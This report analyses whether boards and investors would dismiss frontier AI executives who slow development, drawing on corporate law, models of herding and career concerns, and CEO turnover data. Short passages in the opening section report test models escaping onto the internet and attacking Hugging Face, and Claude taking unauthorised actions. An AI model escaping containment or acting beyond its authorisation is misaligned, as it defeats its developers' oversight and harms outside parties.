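# Do Investors and Boards Replace AI Executives Who Slow Frontier Development?

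## What counts as slowing, and who can remove an AI company's chief

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Each has a leader who decides how soon the next model arrives, within limits set by other people who can usually also dismiss the leader. Whether they would dismiss a leader for choosing to go slower became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work for safety reasons and their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both spoke in favour of a slower pace for the whole industry.

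An AI executive who slows frontier development slows frontier scaling, which is the building of ever more capable models by using more computing power, data and research effort than before. A company first pretrains a model by training it to predict enormous amounts of text. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. More computing at either stage has tended to produce a better model. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the next, larger round of training, so a company that stops scaling for long may lose both customers and investors.

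A leader might accept that risk because capability can grow faster than the means of controlling it. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for this view. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of models with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the problem.

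### Five ways to go slower

"Slowing" covers several quite different decisions, and investors have reason to mind some of them much more than others.

The most visible way to slow down is to finish a model and then delay or withhold its release. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A milder version is to give selected partners a model before everyone else. Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes this at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Either way, the company can keep using the model for research, so it gives up sales for a while but perhaps very little of its technical lead.

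Stopping a training run is a more serious form of slowing because it delays the model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller ones. Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic shut off its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions. Both pauses followed accidents, and a board that dislikes caution may still accept a pause for repairs. Anthropic's next delay is a clearer example of slowing. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the company's latest model would start at least six weeks late, in January rather than November,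 and said that no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A cap on capability growth limits how fast models may improve, regardless of when each one is released. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. It also proposed that the law block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A company could adopt such a cap alone, but it would be committing to fall further behind any rival without one for as long as the cap lasted, which asks much more of shareholders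 than a six-week delay.

A chief can also slow development by spending less than rivals. Companies commit to computing power years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. A chief who signed for half as much would probably have weaker models some years later without announcing a delay. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the chief was being cautious, saving money or unable to raise it. A company can also keep its budget and move part of it from capability to safety. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored, and Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

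Last, a leader can call for everyone to slow, which by itself does not delay the company's own models. In August 2026, Altman wrote that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. OpenAI has since backed international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would not pace development on its own. The six-week delay a month later showed that this conclusion was too strong, though six weeks is far short of a lasting limit.

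The first four count as deliberate slowing when the leader could have gone faster but held back for safety reasons. The fifth counts only if the company also binds itself. Falling behind means being later or weaker than rivals without having chosen to be. Deliberate slowing and falling behind can look identical from outside, and a leader whose model is late for technical reasons has a strong incentive to describe the delay as prudence.

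### Who hires and fires the chief executive

Delaware's rules matter most here because most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated there. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board directs the company's business, and the bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers hold their posts.

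Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive normally have to go through the board. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which shareholders of a private company signed a document that purported to remove its chief executive, a Mr Schroeder. The court found the document ineffective because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers. The board's power can also be used against a chief executive who controls most of the votes. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, heard by Vice Chancellor Laster (2013), the board of a software company had replaced Eldon Klaassen as chief executive although he held a majority of the votes. Klaassen used those votes to try to remove two of the directors, and then had to sue to establish that he was still in charge.

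In a listed company (one whose shares the public can buy), holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director or the entire board, with or without cause. But some companies divide their directors into classes whose terms end in different years, and shareholders in those companies can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. With three classes, dissatisfied shareholders may need two annual elections to win a majority of the board. An activist investor (a shareholder who campaigns to change a company's strategy, board or chief) usually owns only a small part of the shares and has to persuade other shareholders.

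A venture-funded company has the same legal structure but far fewer shareholders, and they negotiate over board seats when they invest. Delaware lets a company's charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. For instance, Anthropic's own account of its governance says that its third large funding round created a board seat to be elected by investors in that round and later ones. The ownership percentages that newspapers print are therefore a poor guide to who can dismiss such a company's chief, which depends on how many board seats there are and who fills each one.

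Removing the chief of a subsidiary is simpler. The parent company holds all or most of the shares, so it can replace the subsidiary's board, and with it the chief, at any time. The leader of an AI laboratory inside a larger technology company is in much the same position, and depends on the support of the parent's chief executive to keep the job.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, but Delaware law treats its members, if it has any, as their equivalent. On many nonprofit boards, the serving directors choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman compare this arrangement to a hospital's in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. If such a board controls a company, a few directors whom no investor chose can dismiss the company's chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

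### Structures that change the balance

A public benefit corporation is a business that pursues both profit and a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require such a company's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director meets the duty to balance these interests by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve of it.

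A court first applied the rules for public benefit corporations to directors' duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, in which shareholders challenged a financing that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek only the best value for shareholders, even when they sell control of the company. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning would help a board that kept a chief executive who had given up revenue for safety.

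The public benefit corporation form would equally help a board that dismissed that chief after weighing the same interests, because it leaves the choice to the directors. The public cannot enforce it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance those interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic wrote that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. It gave this as its reason for adding a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect most of the board.

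Dual-class shares give some holders, usually founders, more votes than their economic stake would bring. They have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who threaten to act, so most directors are reluctant to try. This protects founders whether they want to speed up development or slow it down. The protection is weaker where someone else elects part of the board. At Anthropic, the co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote, but the trust can choose a majority of directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026).

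If removal power means the practical ability to make a chief executive leave, votes are only part of it. Researchers who can find another job within a week can threaten to resign together, and a board may prefer losing one executive to losing the staff. A cloud computing supplier could refuse to extend a contract that the company needs to continue training. The class of Anthropic shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google, generally has no vote, but a company with $800 billion of computing commitments can hardly ignore the firms that provide the computing. Funders have the most influence just before a company needs more money. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026, so a threat to withhold the next round would have had little effect. The same threat might be decisive at a company with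 six months of cash. Such pressure can also save a chief's job, as pressure from staff and Microsoft, the company's main backer, did at OpenAI in 2023.

### What would settle the question

Forced turnover means that a chief executive was dismissed or pushed out, rather than retiring or leaving freely. A forced departure is a clear "yes" only if the leader chose to slow development, people with the power to remove the leader objected to the slowing, and the leader was removed for that reason. A chief who is dismissed because a product was late and poor does not count, because that leader fell behind rather than choosing to slow. A chief who slowed development but was dismissed over false statements to the board, or over losses elsewhere in the business, was removed for conduct or finances, unless there is evidence that these were a pretext. A fund manager's complaint in a newspaper about a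 chief's caution also does not count if the manager has too few votes to act on it and the chief stays.

The best evidence that a chief was removed for slowing development would be a document from before the departure, such as board minutes or an investor's letter, in which someone with the power to act names the slowing as the grievance. Such documents seldom become public except through lawsuits. Delaware's statute lets shareholders remove most directors without cause, and its section on officers does not require a board to explain a dismissal. Boards that do explain tend to use mild language, since a public quarrel can hurt the share price and invite a suit. Timing is weaker evidence, because a chief who leaves three months after a delay may have been likely to leave even before it.

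The other obstacle, which would remain even if every board published its reasons, is that leaders who expect to lose their jobs for slowing will mostly not slow. Suppose ten chief executives want to slow down. Eight know their boards would dismiss them for it, so they continue at full speed. The other two have tolerant boards and slow down. An observer would count two cases of restraint and no dismissals, although a chief executive picked at random would have had an 80% chance of being dismissed for slowing. Dismissals could also be absent because leaders with tolerant boards wrongly expect to be dismissed and so don't slow. A lack of dismissals therefore cannot show that restraint is safe.

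The cases that become public are also likely to be those where slowing carried little risk for the executive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower pace. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, which gave investors no new grievance, though a single day's price doesn't show what they thought of the delay. Amodei also shares control of half the general vote with six co-founders. An executive who has no such votes, runs a company in third place and proposes to wait a year would be taking a very different risk, and Amodei's continued employment is poor evidence of whether that executive would keep the job.

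## What models of herding and career concerns predict

Whether a chief executive dares to slow down depends largely on how the people who can remove them would interpret the decision. Those people cannot observe the executive's ability directly, so they infer it from the executive's decisions, the results and what rivals did. Since about 1980, economists have modeled managers in this position mathematically. The models concern bankers, fund managers and industrial executives, but they make fairly definite predictions about which leaders can act differently from their rivals and when.

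### Copying a rival to protect a reputation

Reputational herding means copying others' decisions against one's own information because a mistake looks worse when made alone than when shared. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gave the standard model of it. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment, and the second sees the first's choice before deciding. Each has private information, called a signal, about whether the investment will pay off. Able managers receive signals that tend to be right, and two able managers tend to receive the same signal. Less able managers receive noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Everyone later learns how the investment turned out, and employers use both decisions and the outcome to revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

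Suppose the two managers run AI companies and must choose between training the next model at full speed and slowing down. Each choice is equally likely to prove right. Half of all leaders are able. An able leader's signal is right 80% of the time, and any other leader's is right 50% of the time. Two able leaders always get the same signal. Observers assume that each leader acts on their own signal. The four possible pairings of able and other leaders are then equally likely, and the table shows how often each result occurs in each pairing.

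| Result for the second leader | Both able | Only second able | Only first able | Neither able | Chance that the second leader is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Right, alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, with the first | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Wrong, alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The last column uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In the top row, the two pairings in which the second leader is able add up to 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 out of a total of 1.85, and 1.20 / 1.85 ≈ 0.65.

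Every leader starts with a 0.50 probability of being able. Being right alone raises that only to 0.53, because two able leaders would have agreed, so the disagreement shows that at least one is not able. Being wrong alone severely damages the second leader's reputation, but being wrong along with the first does little harm, because misleading evidence would have led two able leaders to the same mistake.

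Suppose the first leader goes at full speed and the second leader's signal favours slowing. The two signals cancel out, so the second leader thinks either choice is equally likely to be right. Copying gives an average reputation of 0.56 (halfway between 0.65 and 0.46) and slowing gives 0.33 (halfway between 0.53 and 0.13), so the second leader copies. More sophisticated observers would realise that the second leader would copy whatever the signal, and would learn nothing from the choice. Their estimate would stay at 0.50, still much better than the 0.33 from slowing.

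If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this copying does no harm, since the evidence was evenly balanced anyway. But if wrongly going at full speed would do ten times as much damage as wrongly slowing, evenly balanced evidence is a strong reason to slow, yet the second leader's reputation still depends on going at full speed. The harm also grows with the number of leaders. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that each later manager copies the first, so nobody finds out what the later managers knew. Ten companies could all go at full speed even though nine of their leaders had information against it.

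Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case, which includes the evenly balanced example above. Suppose instead that able leaders' signals are independent. Observers then judge each leader on being right (0.62) or wrong (0.29), whatever the other leader did. If the two choices start out equally likely to be right, a second leader with a conflicting signal has no reputational reason to prefer either one. But if everyone initially thinks full speed has a 60% chance of being right, and the first leader goes at full speed, the second leader's contrary signal cancels the first leader's and the chance is still 60%. Copying then gives the second leader an expected reputation of 0.48, and slowing gives 0.42.

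If the first leader slows instead, a second leader whose own signal favours full speed will still choose full speed, because the two signals cancel out and leave the shared 60% belief in favour of it. So where most people in an industry already favour scaling, a company that speeds up will attract imitators more easily than one that slows down.

Companies can also move together when nobody is protecting a reputation. In an informational cascade, people copy earlier decisions because they infer that those who made them knew something. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe investors who can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Once the investors who bought outnumber those who refused by two, the next investor does best to buy regardless of their own information, and so does everyone after that. When each investor's private signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the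 wrong choice about 43% of the time. The crowd can also change direction quickly, because its choice rests on so little information.

Or AI companies may be making the same choice without copying one another. Devenow and Welch (1996) pointed out that many investors may buy the same stock because they received related news. AI companies have all seen that more computing power tends to produce better models, and would probably all scale even if none could see what the others were doing. The fact that they all scale is therefore weak evidence of reputational herding. A leader who privately wanted to slow down but followed the others anyway would be much better evidence.

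### How a slow year looks from outside

Career concerns are the effect on a manager's choices of wanting to appear able to those who decide on the manager's future. The best-known model of them is Bengt Holmström's, first published in 1982, which Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out and extend. Each year's result is the sum of the manager's ability, the manager's effort and luck. Observers see only the total. They know roughly how much effort to expect, so they subtract that and treat the remainder as a noisy measure of ability. After t years their estimate of ability is

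mₜ = (h₀ × m₀ + t × h × x̄) ÷ (h₀ + t × h)

Here m₀ is observers' original estimate and x̄ is the average yearly result after subtracting expected effort. The precision of the original estimate is h₀, and the precision of a single year's result is h. Precision is higher when there is less uncertainty. The formula is a weighted average of what observers already believed and what they have seen since. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of Holmström's mathematics but leaves his results qualitatively unchanged.

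Suppose h₀ is 4 and h is 1. If a new chief executive's first result falls 10 points short of expectations, their estimated ability drops by 10 × 1/5 = 2 points. For a chief executive who has had ten ordinary years, the precision starts at 14, so the same shortfall lowers the estimate by 10 × 1/15, or about 0.7 points.

Hermalin and Weisbach add a board, which replaces the chief when a successor's expected ability exceeds the chief's by more than the cost of the change. If that cost is 2 points and a successor would be as good as the chief seemed before the bad year, the board replaces the new chief after a 10-point shortfall but keeps the established chief after any shortfall of up to 30 points.

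A chief executive who deliberately slows development lowers the year's result by a chosen amount. If the board knows that amount and believes the slowdown was deliberate, it can add the amount back when judging the executive's ability, so its opinion of that ability doesn't change. It may still object to the lost revenue, but that is a disagreement about strategy. If the board can't tell whether the slowdown was deliberate, or suspects an excuse, it will attribute at least part of the shortfall to low ability. A delay is most believable when the executive announces it in advance, with a fixed length and before anything has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic's six-week postponement had those features.

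A late model is obvious within weeks, but the benefits of slowing are much harder to see. Suppose that caution, if it works, cuts the risk of a serious accident from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of five years without an accident is then 0.99⁵, or 0.951, compared with 0.98⁵, or 0.904, if caution does nothing. Five such years therefore raise the odds that caution worked by only 5% (0.951/0.904). A director who initially thought it 50% likely that caution worked would now think it 51% likely. Doubling the odds would take about 68 years without an accident, while one or more accidents within the first five years would roughly halve them.

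Chief executives get credit for caution sooner when accidents are common. If caution cut the yearly risk of an accident from 20% to 10%, five years without one would raise the odds that caution works by 80%. A chief executive can therefore show much more easily that caution prevents frequent small failures than that it prevents a rare catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is the main reason for slowing.

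Career concerns can also make managers too timid. Hermalin and Weisbach consider a risk-averse executive who can plausibly claim that no worthwhile project is available. If nothing else rewards starting a project, the executive never starts one, because without a result nobody can revise their opinion of the executive. In Stratton's (2026) *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance*, only the current employer sees how well a manager performs. Managers get small raises after unexpectedly strong results and large pay cuts after unexpectedly weak ones, so even those who don't mind risk avoid risky actions. Boards can offer contracts that penalise failure less, an idea the economist Gustavo Manso has modelled.

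Career concerns favor the timid choice, meaning the one observers find unremarkable. For executives at frontier AI companies, that is usually keeping pace with rivals rather than slowing down. A company that declines to enter a new market may attract no attention, but observers will readily notice an AI company that releases nothing while three rivals release new models.

The stock market can strengthen this effect. In Brandenburger and Polak's (1996) model, managers who care about today's share price may make the choice that investors favour, even when the managers have better information. A chief executive whose investors already believe in scaling could face this problem even without a rival to copy.

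### Who can afford to differ

Boards often judge an executive by comparing the company's results with those of similar companies, a practice called relative performance evaluation. This is usually sensible because it keeps executives from being blamed for a recession or credited for a boom. However, *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) showed that it can lead most managers to reject an innovation that is better than the industry standard. The comparison works best among companies doing the same thing, because the same luck affects them all. If a company does something different, its results depend more on luck that the others don't share, and its executive could look incompetent by accident.

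A simplified example shows who would take that chance. Suppose the board dismisses any chief whose result, compared with rivals, falls below a fixed line. Under the standard approach, results follow a bell curve around the chief's usual level, with a standard deviation of one point. A new approach adds half a point on average but doubles the standard deviation. For a chief who usually scores 1.5 points above the line, the new approach raises the risk of dismissal from 7% to 16%, so this chief refuses it even though it is better on average. A star who usually scores six points above the line faces almost no risk under either approach. A chief who usually scores one point below the line has an 84% chance of dismissal under the standard approach and 60% under the new one. This matches Zwiebel's model, where the managers who deviate are the very strong, who can survive a bad result, and the very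 weak, who have little to lose.

Deliberate slowing is a harder choice than Zwiebel's innovation because it will usually make results worse in the short run. If it lowers the expected result by half a point instead of raising it by half a point, and still doubles the standard deviation, the first chief's risk of dismissal rises to 31%. The star's risk is still only 0.3%, while the failing chief's falls to 77%. Slowing therefore slightly improves the failing chief's chances even when it makes results worse on average, which is a reason to be suspicious of a chief who starts to favor caution only after the company has fallen behind.

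In other models too, a strong reputation makes it easier to act on one's own judgment. According to *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with high reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and because their reputations protect them if things go badly. In *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), fund managers with good reputations invest in private information, while those with poor reputations herd. The result for managers with poor reputations conflicts with Zwiebel's conclusion about the weakest managers, so the models don't firmly predict what a chief executive in last place will do.

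Past success can also change the board itself. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modelled a CEO who negotiates with directors over who fills vacant board seats. The CEO's bargaining power comes from appearing more able than any likely successor. In the model, the board sees some earnings and decides whether to keep the CEO. If it does, the two sides agree on the CEO's pay and the new directors. The new board then chooses how closely to monitor the CEO, and may still dismiss them if it learns something bad.

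A successful CEO wants higher pay and less monitoring, and less monitoring is easier to get. The existing directors think they already monitor about the right amount, so they lose very little by monitoring slightly less, whereas an extra dollar of pay costs the company a full dollar. Success therefore tends to produce a friendlier board, which makes the CEO less likely to be fired when results later disappoint.

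To keep the job, a chief executive has to seem better than an untried successor by a definite margin. If the two seem equally good, the board will replace the chief executive, because the successor might turn out to be excellent and the board can replace a bad one.

In this model, a chief who slows development after winning the race has an advantage over one who slows earlier, because the winner has already had a chance to influence who sits on the board. A long slowdown uses up that advantage, since weaker results will reduce the chief's bargaining power when the next seat falls vacant. The model applies poorly to Anthropic, where a trust can choose most of the directors, so a successful chief has less to bargain over.

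### Why caution can spread all at once

Raghuram Rajan's 1994 model of bank lending, as described in *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* (2017), helps explain why a whole industry might suddenly change course. A bank that discovers some of its loans have funded bad projects can end those loans and report a loss, or keep lending to the same borrowers and keep reporting illusory profits. Rajan assumes that observers compare bank managers with one another in good times but not in recessions, when they expect every manager to do badly. So in good times, a bank hides its bad loans while its rivals report profits. When a shock hits all the banks, admitting losses no longer makes a manager look worse than the others, and the banks tighten their lending together. Rajan found that evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s was consistent with this account.

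A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of a reported loss could matter. Suppose that half of bank managers are able. In a good year, 10% of able managers and 40% of the others report losses, so a reported loss lowers the estimated chance that a manager is able from 0.50 to 0.20. In a bad year, 80% of able managers and 90% of the others report losses, so a loss lowers the estimate only to 0.47. A manager with bad loans therefore has a strong incentive to wait for a bad year to report the losses.

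An AI company that pauses for safety makes a similar admission, because pausing implies that it does not fully control its models. The admission is embarrassing while rivals report smooth progress, but much less so after an accident that people blame on the technology as a whole. If people instead blame one company's carelessness, its rivals would still find pausing embarrassing and may even gain customers by continuing. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models under test had escaped onto the internet could have had either effect. Amodei treated it as a warning about the next generation of models in general, and a joint call to slow down followed in September.

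Rajan's model also implies that shared caution may not last. Once memories of the shock fade, observers start comparing companies again, and the first to speed up looks better than the rest. A slowdown prompted by a frightening event will probably end unless the companies have also bound themselves to it.

### Five predictions

Together these models imply five things that one can look for in actual companies.

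1. **Slowing alone is riskier for a chief than slowing with rivals.** A chief who turns out to be wrong alone looks much worse than one who is wrong in company, and a joint slowdown also removes the faster rival that would make the chief look slow. Investors should therefore react worse to a delay at one company than to a similar delay across several. Anthropic's six-week delay is an awkward case for this prediction because the company's shares rose that day, although the company was ahead and the delay was short.

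2. **Boards punish a lag whatever its motive.** When directors cannot tell restraint from failure, a cautious chief and an incompetent one with equally late models should face similar risks. The prediction would be wrong if cautious chiefs regularly survived delays that cost other chiefs their jobs. It should hold least well when a chief has announced the length of the delay and the reason for it beforehand.

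3. **Secure founders deviate more.** Chiefs with voting control, a long record of success or no obvious successor should slow more often than hired managers with none of these. Finding that unprotected managers slow just as often would count against the prediction. Some founders deviating by going faster than everyone else would not, because security allows a leader to differ in either direction.

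4. **Joint slowing follows a visible shock that the companies share.** Coordinated pauses should cluster after accidents that observers blame on the technology, and should weaken as the accident recedes. A joint slowdown that began in a calm period and lasted would be strong evidence against this, as would an industry that sped up after an accident everyone regarded as shared.

5. **Dismissals for caution are rare because exposed leaders conform.** A shortage of dismissals cannot confirm this by itself, so the test is who slows down. If boards are tolerant and chiefs know it, exposed chiefs should slow about as often as protected ones who are equally worried about safety. If fear keeps exposed chiefs in line, nearly all the slowing should come from protected ones, and private messages or testimony should sometimes reveal an exposed chief who wanted to slow and decided against it.

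### How well AI companies fit the assumptions

Some features of AI companies make herding more likely than in the original models. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts more herding when experts have highly correlated information. Leading AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers, test their models on many of the same benchmarks and read the same published work. Their leaders are therefore likely to make the same mistakes, which makes a mistake less damaging to any one leader's reputation.

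Another difference is that nobody may ever learn whether slowing was right. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, observers see how the investment would have turned out even if the manager did not make it. If an AI company slows and no accident follows, observers cannot tell whether slowing prevented one. Suppose the outcome stays hidden for good in the example with two AI leaders. Observers can then judge the second leader only by whether the two agreed, and their estimate is 0.60 after agreement and 0.33 after disagreement. Copying is therefore worth 0.60, slightly more than the 0.56 it was worth when the truth eventually came out.

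However, executives can copy only what they can see their rivals doing. Companies announce new models, but they can keep the size and timing of their training runs secret. Reputational herding should therefore affect release dates and publicly announced spending more than internal decisions. An executive worried about reputation could quietly slow an early stage of training and still release something on schedule, at least for a while.

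The biggest difference between Scharfstein and Stein's model and the AI industry is direct competition. In the model, one manager's investment does not change the return on another's. In AI, a company that slows may lose customers, researchers and investment to a rival that doesn't. Its owners could want it to keep up even if they knew exactly how able its chief executive was. Competition by itself would therefore make it riskier for a company to slow alone than with its rivals, and would lead boards to punish any lag. Evidence for the first two predictions would not show that reputation was the cause. Reputational herding adds to the explanation only where the owners would accept a slower pace but the chief executive is still afraid to choose it.

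The models also assume that a manager cares mainly about what employers think, which is truer of a hired executive who wants another good job than of a founder who is already rich. In Holmström's model, career concerns vanish in a manager's last period of work because there is no future employer to impress. A founder who never expects to work for anyone else is in a similar position, but may care a great deal about keeping control of the company. Some founders also say they care about what AI does to the world, and a leader who cares enough about that will accept some loss of reputation. These motives make founders harder to predict than the managers in the models.

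Perhaps the most serious challenge comes from models of anti-herding, in which people gain by standing out. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is able. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert contradicts the first. If we add this assumption to the example with two AI leaders and their signals conflict, the second leader does better to dissent once being the only able leader is worth about two and a half times as much as being one of two. That is plausible in AI, where investors will pay a great deal for a company that they think has uniquely good judgment. A leader who slowed alone might then attract safety-minded staff and customers who would never have noticed another company keeping pace.

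Wanting to stand out doesn't reliably make executives cautious, though. According to *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, decision makers who want to look competent contradict public information and others' recommendations too often, and some avoid consulting advisers even when the advice is free. Such an executive might slow down when everyone else is racing, but might also ignore an internal safety team or speed up just as the rest of the industry becomes careful.

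Wanting to differ can increase herding. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) shows that people who prefer not to copy others need stronger evidence before they do, so later observers can infer more from each decision to copy. Suppose an AI company wants to keep its reputation for caution but matches its rivals' pace anyway. Other leaders could reasonably infer that it has strong private evidence that the pace is safe, and become less willing to slow down. They would be wrong if the company was only afraid of losing its investors.

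## What studies of dismissed executives and fund managers found

If the models of herding and career concerns are right, boards punish leaders who fall behind, whatever their motive, and leaders who fear dismissal copy their peers. Economists have tested parts of this on thousands of chief executives, fund managers and stock analysts. The data don't show whether anyone slowed down on purpose, but they give an idea of how often people lose these jobs and how much poor results or unusual choices add to the risk.

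### How often boards dismiss a chief executive

Companies rarely say that they have dismissed a chief executive. In August 2024, Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down", and gave no reason. In a regulatory filing the next day, the company described his exit as a termination by the company "without cause", but denied that it had to do with a disagreement. The research firm exechange, which cites this case in *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), scores every departure at the 3,000 or so largest listed American companies for signs of pressure, such as short notice, a short tenure, a weak share price or a vague explanation. By its count, boards forced out 39.8% of the chiefs who left in 2025. The record was 41.6% in 2024, when boards forced out 134 chiefs, equal to about 4.5% of the companies.

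A stricter definition of dismissal gives a much lower figure. The recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, which tracks the largest listed companies in several countries, found that boards led 9% of departures in 2025 and 14% in 2024, according to People Matters' *Global CEO exits jump 21% above eight-year average as boards reset expectations*. The firm's own report, *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), counts 59 departures in 2025 from the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If boards led 9% of those, they removed about 1% of S&P 500 chiefs that year. The economist Luke Taylor gave a long-run average of 2% a year for the Fortune 500 in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). So a chief's risk of dismissal in an ordinary year is about 1% to 5%, depending mostly on what counts as a dismissal.

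CEO departures in the S&P 500 fell to 30 in the first half of 2026, from 36 a year earlier, according to O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026). They suggested that rising stock markets may have eased the pressure for change.

Counts of CEO turnover at technology companies conflict. Russell Reynolds Associates found that departures of technology CEOs halved, from 40 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, and one of its consultants said that many boards were reluctant to change leaders amid so much other change. But Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) found that the number of new CEOs in technology, media and telecommunications rose from 18 to 33. The two firms track different companies, and neither count separates dismissals from retirements. Spencer Stuart also wrote that boards had less patience with CEOs who were slow to transform their organisations for AI. However,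 the firm was interpreting the year's events and did not measure boards' patience, and its remark concerns companies that adopt AI, not those that build it.

### How much poor results matter

Because so many forced exits look voluntary, Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how many departures, whether classed as forced or voluntary, would not have happened if the company had performed well. Suppose that 12% of CEOs leave in a typical year, but only 6% would leave if every company performed well. Half of the departures are then due to performance, even if all those CEOs officially retired. Jenter and Lewellen estimated that 38% to 55% of departures were due to performance, well above the share that earlier studies had classed as forced. In those studies, CEOs in the worst-performing tenth of companies had a yearly risk of forced exit only two to six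 percentage points higher than CEOs in the best-performing tenth.

Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem to learn slowly about a CEO's ability and to act as if that ability often changes. Holmström's model treats ability as fixed. If directors think ability can decline, they give past successes less weight, and an established executive who slows development has less protection than the model implies.

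The link with performance also varies from year to year. Herbst-Bayliss and Binnie (2025) reported in *The most precarious job in America's boardrooms* that 42% of the S&P 500 companies that changed leaders in 2024 were in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns, so chief executives in that quarter were about twice as likely to leave as the others. The gap nearly closed in 2025, when turnover was 14% in the bottom quarter and 12% in the rest, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025). These rates include planned retirements, so boards may have cared about poor results as much as before.

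Many chief executives nevertheless keep their jobs through bad years. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modelled a board that learns about its chief executive's ability over time and weighs the expected benefit of a successor against the cost of the change. The model produced as few dismissals as actually occur only when that cost was at least $200 million.

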